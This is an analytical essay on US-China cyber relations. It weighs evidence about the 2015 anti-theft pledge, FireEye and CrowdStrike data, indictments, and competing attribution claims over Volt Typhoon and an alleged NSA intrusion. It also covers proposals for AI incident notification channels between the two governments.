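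If missing evidence is the problem, Washington could address it by providing the evidence. A Chinese specialist makes this case in the EastWest Institute's *EastWest Direct*, an interview that discusses Operation Aurora, an intrusion into Google. The specialist argues that if the Americans suspected China, they should have sent detailed evidence through some channel so that Chinese agencies could investigate and the two sides could reach a conclusion they both accepted. The specialist also admits that China then had no central body coordinating cyber matters. When the Americans blame all of China, no single Chinese agency is likely to take responsibility.

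This explanation is almost the reverse of the rivalry argument. The Chinese specialist wants detailed evidence, which is what an American intelligence service would least like to hand over. Levite and colleagues report that Americans would likely respond that Chinese officials know perfectly well that no country gives up its best sources, and that they control their own networks closely enough to know whether an accusation is true.

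A third complaint is that the United States has indicted and sanctioned Chinese citizens while asking Chinese ministries for help. Lu argues that a government accused in public wonders why the accuser didn't use an existing channel, and then loses confidence in that channel. Lu also objects that American prosecutors apply ordinary criminal law to intelligence gathering, which the United States itself conducts. American security companies and newspapers also make accusations, and they would continue whatever Beijing did, so Beijing gains little by cooperating. In Lu's view, this makes Beijing less willing to take part in cyber talks at all.

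Finally, Beijing complains that Washington shuts Chinese companies out. The clearest case is the suspension of Huawei in September 2019 from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association whose members share information about attacks and help each other stop them. The US government had recently tightened its export rules for Huawei, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), it was unclear whether information shared among members counted as a restricted export of technology. TechNode (2019) suggested that the suspension could put many of Huawei's users at risk because they would no longer benefit from the information members shared.

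FIRST did not want to suspend Huawei. Fierce Network's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* describes the suspension as temporary and quotes the forum's executive director, Chris Gibson, who argued that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders. The case shows that an American trade measure could cut a major Chinese company off from routine defensive information, even though the people running the exchange wanted the company to stay. It is not evidence that the United States had expelled China from technical cooperation, because the forum still had Chinese members, including the technology company Alibaba.

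Chinese officials see this as part of a pattern. In March 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told a UN working group on cyber issues that the containment of "specific countries" had spread from individual companies to the entire digital ecosystem. In May 2026 it complained of a "certain country" that smears and suppresses foreign digital companies. But Beijing is itself wary of non-governmental participants in the UN talks. In July 2025 the ministry argued that the talks could succeed without them, and that quite a few of them had become tools some governments use to spread disinformation.

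Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies a milder version of this account to AI in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao argues that American policy is contradictory because Washington wants to discuss shared risks from AI but treats Chinese AI development as a threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. In Xiao's view, the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical, and both sides should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Unlike the official statements, the article also criticizes Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks. Xiao also worries about reciprocal moves, including on the Chinese side, where a government database reported what it called a backdoor in the American model Claude and Alibaba then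 banned the model internally.

If Beijing's account is right, the flow of AI notices will depend on how Washington behaves. China would be more likely to answer a private notice with evidence attached than a public accusation. New sanctions could halt the exchange, including notices about accidents unrelated to spying. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that China has often asked the United States to relax its controls on computer chips as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government says it may no longer feel the need to link the two, because Chinese models have improved so much. China also worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead, so it would probably not answer an American request for details about a Chinese model's failure.

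### Poor design

People who study confidence-building measures say that rivalry and resentment need not prevent all cooperation. These measures are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as notices and hotlines, meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Governments adopt them because they do not trust each other, so distrust alone cannot explain why a measure fails.

*Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) is the main scholarly source for this view. Its model is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to give notice of large military exercises. At first, states were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. By 2011, later agreements had lowered the threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks and lengthened the notice to 42 days. The participants began with a small promise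 about a specific event and extended it over several decades, without having to settle their larger disputes first.

In Levite and colleagues' volume, Scott Collard, a US naval officer, draws a similar lesson from encounters at sea. American and Soviet ships and aircraft used to harass one another at close range, sometimes fatally. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that required advance notice of dangerous activities, let them raise disputes privately through their attachés, and had officials meet every year to review how it was working. Raising disputes privately reduced the pressure to respond to each incident in public.

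Borghard and Lonergan distinguish between information about attackers, information about weaknesses and repairs, and information about a government's own policies. They think that measures for sharing information have a reasonable chance of adoption, especially through computer emergency response teams, of which more than 420 were operating in over 80 countries, and that contact points for a crisis are feasible. But they consider it unrealistic to notify a rival of cyber exercises or let it observe them, because an observer could learn about weaknesses to exploit or tools to defend against. They note that the 2015 agreement was limited to economic matters, probably because both governments saw lasting value in cyber capabilities for national security. They agree with the rivalry explanation on this point, but disagree with it about how much the governments could share without revealing secrets.

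By these standards, the arrangements of 2013 to 2017 were too broad, because a dispute over one subject could hold up all the others. The hotline apparently had little routine traffic to keep it in working order. The talks did not always include the right people either. Segal says the PLA's representatives at official talks came from its foreign affairs office rather than its cyber units, and he recommends talks between the operators themselves.

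On this view, a better channel would be narrow, routine and civilian. Two named engineers might exchange a test message every month and a short notice whenever a serious failure crossed the border, without discussing who was responsible. Levite and colleagues propose something similar for ransomware, narrowly tailored so that neither government feels it is endorsing the other's cyber strategy by taking part.

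Other analysts have recommended nearly the opposite. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), the RAND study that the World Economic Forum summarises, advises Washington to link cyber negotiations more closely to the health of the whole relationship. It also says that an agreement on cyber rules would need a mutually approved way to determine whether one side had broken it. These recommendations may make sense for an agreement that restrains hacking, where one side has to give up something valuable and needs a reason to do so. A notification requires much less, and if it accuses no one, the two sides don't need a way to judge whether an accusation is true.

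In 2026 several people extended the argument for narrow channels to AI. Xiao suggests beginning with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Elmgren and Koh's proposal for factual notices without attribution takes a similar approach. On 20 September, four days before Xi's trip to the United States, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that such a system only requires the two sides to recognise that they are both vulnerable, not to build strategic trust first. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun likewise recommends concentrating on less sensitive, non-military subjects, since nuclear weapons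 and other strategic systems leave little room for openness.

Xiao and Sun therefore accept parts of two explanations. They agree with Beijing that America's sanctions and focus on rivalry do harm, but they think a modest channel could work before the wider relationship improves.

A good design would have to deal with problems specific to AI. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, and *Deep mutual distrust* reports that this makes it harder for the Americans to know whom to negotiate with. Seth Center, who led the American team at an earlier AI dialogue, told the same publication that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit such a new and changeable subject. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Borghard and Lonergan wanted companies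 to take part in cyber measures for much the same reason. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system is easily achievable, but he doubted whether the two governments would use it effectively and noted that it left out the private sector.

If the design explanation is right, the details of the channel will matter more than the state of the relationship. A channel that technical staff test regularly and keep separate from trade talks should carry malfunction notices even during a tariff dispute. If it is just one item in a broad dialogue between political leaders, it will probably lapse as its predecessors did. Some of this will be visible before a serious incident, because a channel that nobody has tested after a year is unlikely to work in an emergency.

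### Four points of disagreement

The three explanations give different answers to four questions about evidence that already exists or that could be gathered.

The explanations differ partly over whether the 2015 agreement changed what China did. If it reduced commercial theft, then rivals can make promises that affect their behaviour, and pessimism about a further agreement is harder to justify. People who stress rivalry would expect China to have hidden its operations better, or to have cut back for reasons of its own. People who blame design would expect an improvement that faded once the meetings stopped. According to Lu, Beijing says that it has kept to the agreement and that some American accusations stretch its terms.

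The explanations also differ on whether the two governments can settle who was to blame for an incident or should leave the question aside. Beijing says that an accuser should produce its evidence. On the rivalry view, the accuser often cannot, because the evidence would reveal how the accuser obtained it. Those who want narrow channels would leave blame out of the message. Levite and colleagues propose a compromise. The victim would complain privately, and the suspected government would investigate and report back. The victim would go public only if it received no good-faith response within a set period.

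The explanations also differ on whether a government can warn another about an incident without giving it information it could use in an attack. People who emphasise rivalry say this is rarely possible. The design explanation depends on it being possible, at least for the bare fact of an incident and for flaws that already have a fix. In asking for detailed evidence, Beijing seems to assume that Washington could provide it without serious damage to itself.

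Finally, the explanations disagree about whether a channel can survive bad relations. If Beijing is right, a channel will go quiet whenever Washington imposes sanctions or announces indictments, however well it is designed. If the design explanation is right, a narrow technical line should keep working through such quarrels. If the rivalry explanation is right, a line may stay open because both governments want to avoid an unintended war, but they will seldom use it to share anything that would help the other defend its networks.

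## Whether the 2015 agreement reduced commercial theft

China-based hacking of American companies fell sharply around the time of the 2015 agreement, but the fall began more than a year before Obama and Xi made their pledge against commercial theft. By the end of 2018, the US government was publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge. The pledge's effect is hard to judge, partly because most of the debate relies on one company's figures.

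### What FireEye counted

*Redline Drawn* (2016) is a report by FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins and monitors customers' networks. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network. American organisations suffered 182 of these, and organisations in 25 other countries suffered 80.

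The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014. FireEye published the monthly figures only as a graph. Chua (2017) estimated them by eye in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, at about 35 in December 2014, 15 in August 2015, 10 in September 2015 and 3 in May 2016. The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September 2015, so most of the drop came before it. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that FireEye found a 90% fall over two years, steepest in the summer just before the agreement.

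Chua still thinks the agreement mattered. The number of compromises fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015, and by 70% between September 2015 and the following May. It also varied less from month to month after the agreement. Chua concludes that the agreement sped up and steadied a decline that other events had started. This evidence is fairly weak, because the 70% fall was a drop of only seven compromises, and discovering a few more later would change the figure considerably. A number that falls from 10 to 3 also has less room to vary than one that starts at 35, whatever caused the fall.

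FireEye's figures have other limits. The company could count only intrusions it found on its customers' networks or in investigations that victims hired it to do. It acknowledges that its coverage varied by region but considers the overall picture reasonable. The counts for the last few months are probably too low, because the report could not include, for example, an April 2016 intrusion that the victim discovered in 2017. The line on the graph would also fall if victims removed intruders sooner. The count does not measure how much the intruders took.

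FireEye's count of break-ins is the best-known evidence about the 2015 pledge, but it does not directly measure commercial theft, which is all the pledge banned. The count includes break-ins at government bodies as well as companies, and it does not separate commercial theft from spying for national security.

Even so, the fall was probably real. Other security companies told Reuters that Chinese hackers had turned to targets elsewhere. CrowdStrike, an American competitor of FireEye, had seen more spying on Russian and Ukrainian military targets, Indian political groups and the Mongolian mining industry. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab said one group appeared to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and moved on to Russian government and diplomatic targets. Chua notes that nearly every commentator on the agreement had relied on FireEye's report without testing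 it, and compares the report with Hackmageddon, a separate source on attacks worldwide. But a worldwide total is a poor check on one country, because more attacks by others could hide a Chinese decline, as Chua concedes.

Hacking of companies continued after the agreement. FireEye found 13 groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data theft there. At an American technology company, intruders gathered files about navigational software, probably in preparation for stealing them. A senior Obama administration official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment" of whether China was complying.

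### The attacks that CrowdStrike blocked

CrowdStrike reported attempts to hack five technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). The first came on 26 September, the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike attributed the attempts to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government and said its software had blocked them all. It argued that the main benefit of breaking into such companies would be to steal trade secrets rather than to gather traditional intelligence.

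emptywheel's *Cloudstrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof* (2015) objects that the pledge depends on what a government does with the stolen information. Since the intruders took nothing, nobody could observe how they would have used it. The type of company doesn't settle the matter either. Governments break into technology companies to reach those companies' users, and the United States had itself listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. The blog does not claim the attempts were innocent, only that 11 blocked intrusions could not prove a violation.

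CrowdStrike partly accepted this. Its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, later said the company was not saying China had violated the agreement, as quoted in Carr (2015), *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*. Carr also points out that security companies had a commercial reason to name China, because such reports attracted chief executives and newspapers. He doubts that the companies could reliably distinguish government hackers from independent ones in China.

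CrowdStrike's report is compatible with FireEye's. CrowdStrike counted failed attempts and FireEye counted successful ones, so one number could stay high while the other fell. CrowdStrike's report also covered only three weeks, and some operations already under way might have continued for a time even if Xi had ordered a halt. The report is good evidence that hacking did not end with the announcement, but little evidence of whether it later declined.

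### Why the intrusions fell

The American indictment of five PLA officers best matches the timing of the decline's start. The Justice Department announced it in May 2014, and FireEye's numbers began to fall around the middle of that year. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Reuters that the indictment had contributed, along with the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment caused by a 2013 report in which his firm, Mandiant, exposed a PLA hacking unit. The sustained decline came more than a year after Mandiant's report, so exposure by a private company was probably not enough on its own. However, the evidence from timing is a single match between dates, and the Chinese government was changing considerably during the same period.

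Obama signed the sanctions order only in April 2015, so the threat of sanctions cannot explain the decline in 2014, but it fits the steep drop in summer 2015. Rollins and colleagues noted in mid-October that the Treasury had not yet penalised anyone under the order, so any effect must have come from the threat alone. But China also wanted a smooth state visit, and FireEye suggests that hackers may have held back to avoid bad publicity. The monthly figures do not show how much each motive contributed to the drop.

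Xi's campaign against corruption began before either American measure. In January 2013 he promised to pursue "tigers and flies", meaning senior and junior officials. Its targets included officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes, and FireEye expected it to curb unauthorised hacking. In February 2014 Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security. Both steps came early enough to explain a decline that began in mid-2014, although neither accounts for why it began then rather than six months earlier or later.

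China's military reorganisation is harder to date. Xi placed the PLA's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, about 18 months after the decline began. Preparations may have disrupted the hackers' work earlier, but the formal change could at most have helped keep the number low. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye in linking the decline to Xi's own plans.

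American pressure and Chinese reform may have reinforced each other. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued in Lawfare in June 2016 that American exposure of the hackers helped Xi identify and control units that were acting without authority. He thought "cooperation" described this better than "coercion". If he is right, the pledge was easy for Xi to make, because it committed him to something he was already trying to do.

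Much of the theft may have continued but become harder to notice. According to Segal, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the 2014 indictment had moved much of the hacking from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security. He quotes Bill Evanina, a senior American counterintelligence official, who said in 2015 that companies had given "no indication" that anything had changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* reported in June 2016 that some experts thought the hackers had simply changed their methods.

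FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in methods. One group replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them. Another stopped attacking organisations in the United States but continued to use American servers for operations elsewhere. A third kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. This counts against the idea that Beijing gave every group a single order to stop or to hide. But FireEye could describe only the groups it knew about, and if quieter operators had taken over the work, they would have left fewer traces.

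The agreement cannot have started the decline. At most, it added to the last part of the decline and helped keep the number low for about a year. Xi's reforms and the pressure that led to the agreement probably account for more of the change than the pledge itself.

### The evidence that China broke the pledge

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 20 December 2018. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes the indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the hacking group APT10. Prosecutors said they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

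APT10 allegedly broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. The hackers disguised malicious files as ordinary system files on a provider's machines and stole administrators' passwords. They used the passwords to enter the networks of the provider's clients, packed data into encrypted files, and moved it through another client's network before taking it out. The campaign reached a bank, a biotechnology firm, a mining company and other companies across at least 12 countries.

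The campaign ran from about 2014 into 2018. If the charges are accurate, hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security were entering many companies through a few service providers while FireEye's count was falling. This is some of the best public evidence that part of the theft had moved to operators who were harder to detect.

Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. He also said that in late 2018 his department had brought three cases accusing people of committing crimes on behalf of part of the ministry. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, writes that the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies including China, adopted a commitment in almost identical words two months after the Washington summit.

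But the charges did not require prosecutors to prove a violation of the agreement. Zhu and Zhang faced charges of conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, none of which depends on whether the hackers meant to give a company a competitive advantage. The department's announcement does not name a Chinese company that received the data. Rosenstein inferred a commercial purpose mainly from the choice of victims, many of them in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had selected for development. That is reasonable, but other alleged victims, such as the US Navy and NASA, were plausible targets for ordinary spying.

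China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless and said the prosecution seriously violated the norms of international relations, according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. China's public position had not changed since 2016, when a spokeswoman responded to FireEye's report by saying that China opposed commercial cyber espionage "in all forms", CyberScoop reported.

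Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In May 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reviewed the measures it had taken against China under this law. It concluded that they had led China to take steps towards ending some of its practices for acquiring foreign technology, but that China had persisted and "even become more aggressive", particularly through cyber intrusions and theft. USTR was not a neutral judge, because it was deciding whether its own measures were still justified. Its finding also covers attempts to acquire foreign technology in general, and the 2015 pledge did not forbid attempts made for military use.

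Suppose that intruders from China copied the source code of the hypothetical blood-ordering software. China would have broken its pledge if the government had knowingly supported the theft so that a Chinese company could use the code to sell a cheaper product, but not if a military medical service had wanted to learn how American hospitals manage blood in an emergency. Both thefts could leave the same traces on the supplier's servers. FireEye says the theft of navigational technology, which has military, security and economic uses, is similarly difficult to classify without knowing what happens to the data afterwards.

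Neither president said where he drew this line in 2015. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may regard the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as a matter of national security, and therefore as permitted. American officials made the line less clear during Trump's first term, when they began to describe economic security as part of national security. Burke also considers whether China never intended to keep the pledge for long, or whether Xi saw it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office.

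The 2015 agreement is no clearer when applied to AI. In the September 2026 dispute over Chinese companies extracting the output of American models, for example, the text does not settle whether copying a model's output is theft of intellectual property, or whether a government that merely knows about the copying has "knowingly supported" it.

### Whether indictments work

After 2014, American prosecutors indicted foreign hackers much more often. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets of charges, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Some of the charges concerned online influence operations as well as hacking.

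The best-known critics of indicting Chinese hackers are Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. Williams returned to the argument in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, after prosecutors charged Chinese hackers over the huge 2017 theft of personal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax. The defendants live in China and will almost certainly never stand trial. Williams cites many media and government reports that state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished, and concludes that the policy looks like a "spectacular failure" if its purpose is deterrence.

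Defenders of the indictments can point out that intrusions began to decline around the time of the first one, in 2014. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took that indictment much more seriously than American sceptics did. Indictments may also have purposes other than deterrence. Rosenstein argued that detailed public charges, supported by statements from other victimised countries, would make it difficult for China to "feign ignorance".

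Both sides may be right about different years. The 2014 indictment was the first of its kind, and within 16 months Washington was also credibly threatening sanctions and Xi wanted an upcoming summit to go well. By December 2018 indictments were familiar and the two countries were already in a trade dispute, so another set of charges put little new pressure on China. The first indictment also did harm that the critics' measure of deterrence doesn't include. China responded by suspending the Cyber Working Group, so the American action that best fits the start of the decline in hacking also ended the first official talks about sharing information.

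### A ban on theft and a duty to inform

China's behavior after 2014 gives some reason to think that it will restrain its hackers when Washington exposes them and threatens a penalty, and when China's leader has his own reasons to control them. There is less reason to think that a written ban is enough. Whether a theft violated the 2015 agreement depended on its purpose, which the victim usually could not observe, so China could deny a violation even when the evidence of a break-in was strong.

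The FireEye and CrowdStrike figures show very little about whether the U.S. and Chinese governments can share information. Both companies collected their evidence from their customers, and none of their figures show how often either government answered the other's requests. China could have ended all commercial theft without handing over any server logs, or helped with every fraud case while the theft continued.

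A promise to share information may also be harder to enforce than a ban on theft. A company whose designs are stolen may find traces of the intrusion on its network and complain to the US government, which can then threaten sanctions. If Chinese officials learned of a danger to hospitals in Ohio and said nothing, the hospitals would probably never find out that the officials had known.

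## Whether the two governments can agree on who was responsible

American prosecutors could accuse China of breaking the 2015 pledge only after deciding who the hackers worked for, and China rejected their conclusion. A briefing from the National Bureau of Asian Research (2015), published the month the pledge was made, had already described attribution as a point of contention. Lu Chuanying, writing in Levite and colleagues' volume, calls public attribution a major hurdle to cooperation between the two countries in cyberspace. Two recent disputes, one over an American accusation and the other over a Chinese one, suggest that better evidence of who was responsible often would not help the two governments agree or share information.

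### How investigators identify an attacker

When the hypothetical blood-supply company's servers fail, investigators have to find out whether there was an attack, which can take a while. Iran seems at first to have mistaken the effects of Stuxnet for ordinary malfunctions, and Levite and colleagues warn that even a long investigation may not show whether a flaw was an accident or sabotage.

If someone did attack the company, the investigators collect technical traces, such as the address of the server in Guangdong that controlled the intrusion, a malicious file, and the hours at which the intruders typed commands. The company can easily publish these traces because they come from its own machines. But the traces are weak evidence of who was responsible, because intruders can plant misleading ones.

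The investigators then compare this intrusion with others to look for patterns. Perhaps the same unusual sequence of commands appeared at three other hospital suppliers, all of which also serve military hospitals. That would suggest that one group carried out all four intrusions and that its motive was not money. Security vendors often publish such comparisons, although this shows the group which habits to change. A pattern can link a group to its earlier intrusions without revealing who employs it.

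To identify the employer, investigators usually need intelligence from inside the attackers' own networks. An American agency might have access to an officer's computer in China and read the message in which he assigns the job. Levite and colleagues say that intelligence is often indispensable for learning who is behind an operation, and that penetrating an adversary's networks improves the chances of getting it. The public often never sees the evidence that convinces officials. If Washington published the message, the officer's ministry would know which computer to replace, and outsiders might still not be persuaded, because they could not tell whether the message was genuine.

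When officials lack intelligence about who was responsible, they may reason from how the suspected country is governed. Levite and colleagues argue that if a government closely monitors its population and repeatedly fails to stop intruders after being warned, it is probably at least tolerating them. American officials find this argument persuasive about China, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept it because it makes their system of government part of the evidence against them.

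Finally, political leaders decide whether to name anyone. They consider how sure the analysts are, which sources an announcement might expose, whether they could learn more by quietly watching the intruders, and whether the other government would retaliate. Insurance can also matter, since an insurer may refuse to pay for damage that a government has called an act of war. According to Levite and colleagues, Western governments more often say that a state was responsible without naming it, and when they do name one, they feel obliged to release some details and take some action. So a government that stays silent may still have a suspect, and the timing of an accusation may have little to do with when the evidence arrived.

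### The evidence on Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that broke into American infrastructure. In May 2023 Microsoft described it as a state-sponsored actor based in China, active since mid-2021, with victims in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It published file fingerprints, a detailed account of the group's methods, and searches that defenders could run on their own networks. It did not explain how it concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state.

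The American agencies went further in February 2024, in CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The American agencies confirmed that the group had broken into several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies had "high confidence" that it was preparing to move from office computers to the equipment that runs physical services, so that it could disrupt those services in a crisis or war.

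The agencies based this judgment on their own work at the victims' sites. Spies usually steal documents, but these intruders took passwords and then did little except explore the network and return to check that they could still get in. They probably copied one victim's database of user passwords from three servers over four years. At another victim, they reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

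This is good evidence of the group's purpose, but weaker evidence of who it worked for. The intruders left relatively few identifying traces because they mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, deleted logs, and routed their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Readers had to take much of the agencies' basis for blaming Beijing on trust.

### China's counter-reports

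In April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and two partners, one of them the Chinese security company 360, published *Volt Typhoon* (2024), which argues that Microsoft and the allied governments had labelled the group Chinese "without any attribution details". It then uses their evidence to propose a different culprit. CVERC looked up 29 file fingerprints from the 2023 publications on VirusTotal, a Google service that stores information about suspicious files. VirusTotal had records of 13, which CVERC associated with five internet addresses. All five also appeared in an April 2023 report by ThreatMon, an American security company, about a ransomware gang called Dark Power. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group.

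CVERC also called the whole affair a swindle to get money from Congress. The heads of several American cyber agencies had testified about Volt Typhoon to a congressional committee on 31 January 2024, a few days before the deadline for the president's budget request. The request that followed included $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies, which CVERC says was a 10% increase.

CVERC had also noticed that the list of addresses was hidden behind the picture on the back cover of ThreatMon's report. In a second publication, in July 2024, it cited an anonymous source at ThreatMon who supposedly said intelligence agencies had manipulated the company into removing the list. ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company had removed the list because later analysis suggested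 it might be wrong, and that the company's research did not support a connection between the two groups. Trellix, another American company whose work CVERC had cited, said the same of its own research.

The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* describes another misreading. The security company Mandiant had written that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon breaking into a particular brand of remote-access equipment. CVERC presented this as contradicting CISA's warning that the group exploited such equipment. But Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself.

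CVERC's own figures also count against the Dark Power theory. It acknowledges that the five addresses were connected with many different attacks, and one address was associated with all 13 files. An address that turns up so widely is poor evidence that any two groups are the same. The two groups also behave differently. Dark Power steals a victim's data, encrypts the files and leaves a ransom note, so it needs the victim to notice. Volt Typhoon's intruders spent years trying to avoid detection, and nothing in the American account suggests that they asked for money.

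The budget theory is even weaker. A wish for money could explain why American officials publicised a threat, but it is not evidence that they invented one. The Record notes that Bitdefender, Secureworks and other companies also reported Volt Typhoon intrusions. Security companies gain from frightening their customers, as Chinese scholars often point out, but Bitdefender is Romanian and has no obvious stake in CISA's budget.

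By October 2024 CVERC had a different theory. Its report *Volt Typhoon III* called the affair a "False Flag" operation, meaning one designed to look like someone else's work. The main evidence was Marble, an American toolkit that disguises the origin of malicious code and can insert text in Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Persian or Russian. If genuine, the code shows that American intelligence had a way to frame other countries, but not that anyone used it in this case. It would also have been an odd choice, because the Volt Typhoon intruders rarely used malicious code after breaking in. *China's Influence Ops*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security company, found no new evidence in CVERC's report and traced much of it to old leaks. SentinelLABS suspects that CVERC partly wanted to weaken American support for Section 702, a surveillance law that probably helps the United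 States track Chinese hackers.

The day after the October report appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry endorsed the two earlier reports. In its *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths* (2024), spokeswoman Mao Ning cited them as showing that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group. CVERC tried to connect the two theories by arguing that American agencies can imitate criminal gangs, but it did not show that they had imitated this gang.

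CVERC's complaint that the accusers had published little evidence of who employed the group is fair, but its own explanation has much weaker support than theirs. The two sides also had the same 29 fingerprints and reached opposite conclusions, which shows how little published indicators can do to settle who was responsible.

### What American officials heard in Geneva

Chinese officials may have come close to acknowledging the intrusions in private. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article about a secret meeting in December 2024. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said that most of the American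 delegation understood them as a tacit admission and a warning.

The meeting took place in Geneva, according to *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025). CPO Magazine reports that Nate Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, led the American side, and that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, made the remarks. Fick's colleagues briefed the Trump transition team on what they had heard.

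The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian denied the story twice. On 11 April 2025, the day after the Journal published it, he told reporters that it distorted the facts (Global Times, *'Distortion of facts'*, 2025). Three days later he called it "complete disinformation" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025).

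The Journal's account is plausible, but it is not strong evidence by itself because it depends on anonymous Americans interpreting a vague remark. A foothold in American water systems could deter Washington from defending Taiwan only if Washington knew the foothold was China's, but a public admission would give the United States a justification for retaliating. A Chinese official who wanted to deter the United States without giving it that justification might hint in private while the ministry denied everything in public. However, an outsider would see much the same thing if the Americans had misunderstood the official.

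The delegations also discussed Salt Typhoon, a campaign against American telecommunications companies that, according to SC Media, exposed US officials' text messages and phone calls. GovCon Exec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* describes a joint warning from American, Canadian, Japanese and other agencies about Chinese state-backed intruders in telecommunications, government and military networks. Listening to officials' calls is ordinary espionage, so even proof that Beijing ordered it would not have shown that China broke its 2015 pledge.

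### China's accusation over the time centre

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which maintains the country's standard time. Such an attack could cause communication failures, power cuts and failed space launches, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025). The operation began on 25 March 2022, according to CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025). The NSA allegedly used a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign smartphone brand to take control of employees' phones and steal information. It then attacked the centre's internal networks with 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons", according to the ministry's account in Fortune (2025).

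The ministry described its evidence as conclusive, but outsiders could check very little of its account. It did not name the phone brand, so independent researchers can't test whether the flaw existed, and other owners of the same phone can't protect themselves. Researchers also can't assess the claim about the 42 tools without examining them. Even a genuine NSA tool would not prove that the NSA had used it, because others can use leaked tools. SentinelLABS notes that Russia used leaked NSA tools in a destructive attack.

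The US government was never likely to settle who was responsible. If the NSA was, the US government would probably not say so, and the Chinese government would not believe a denial.

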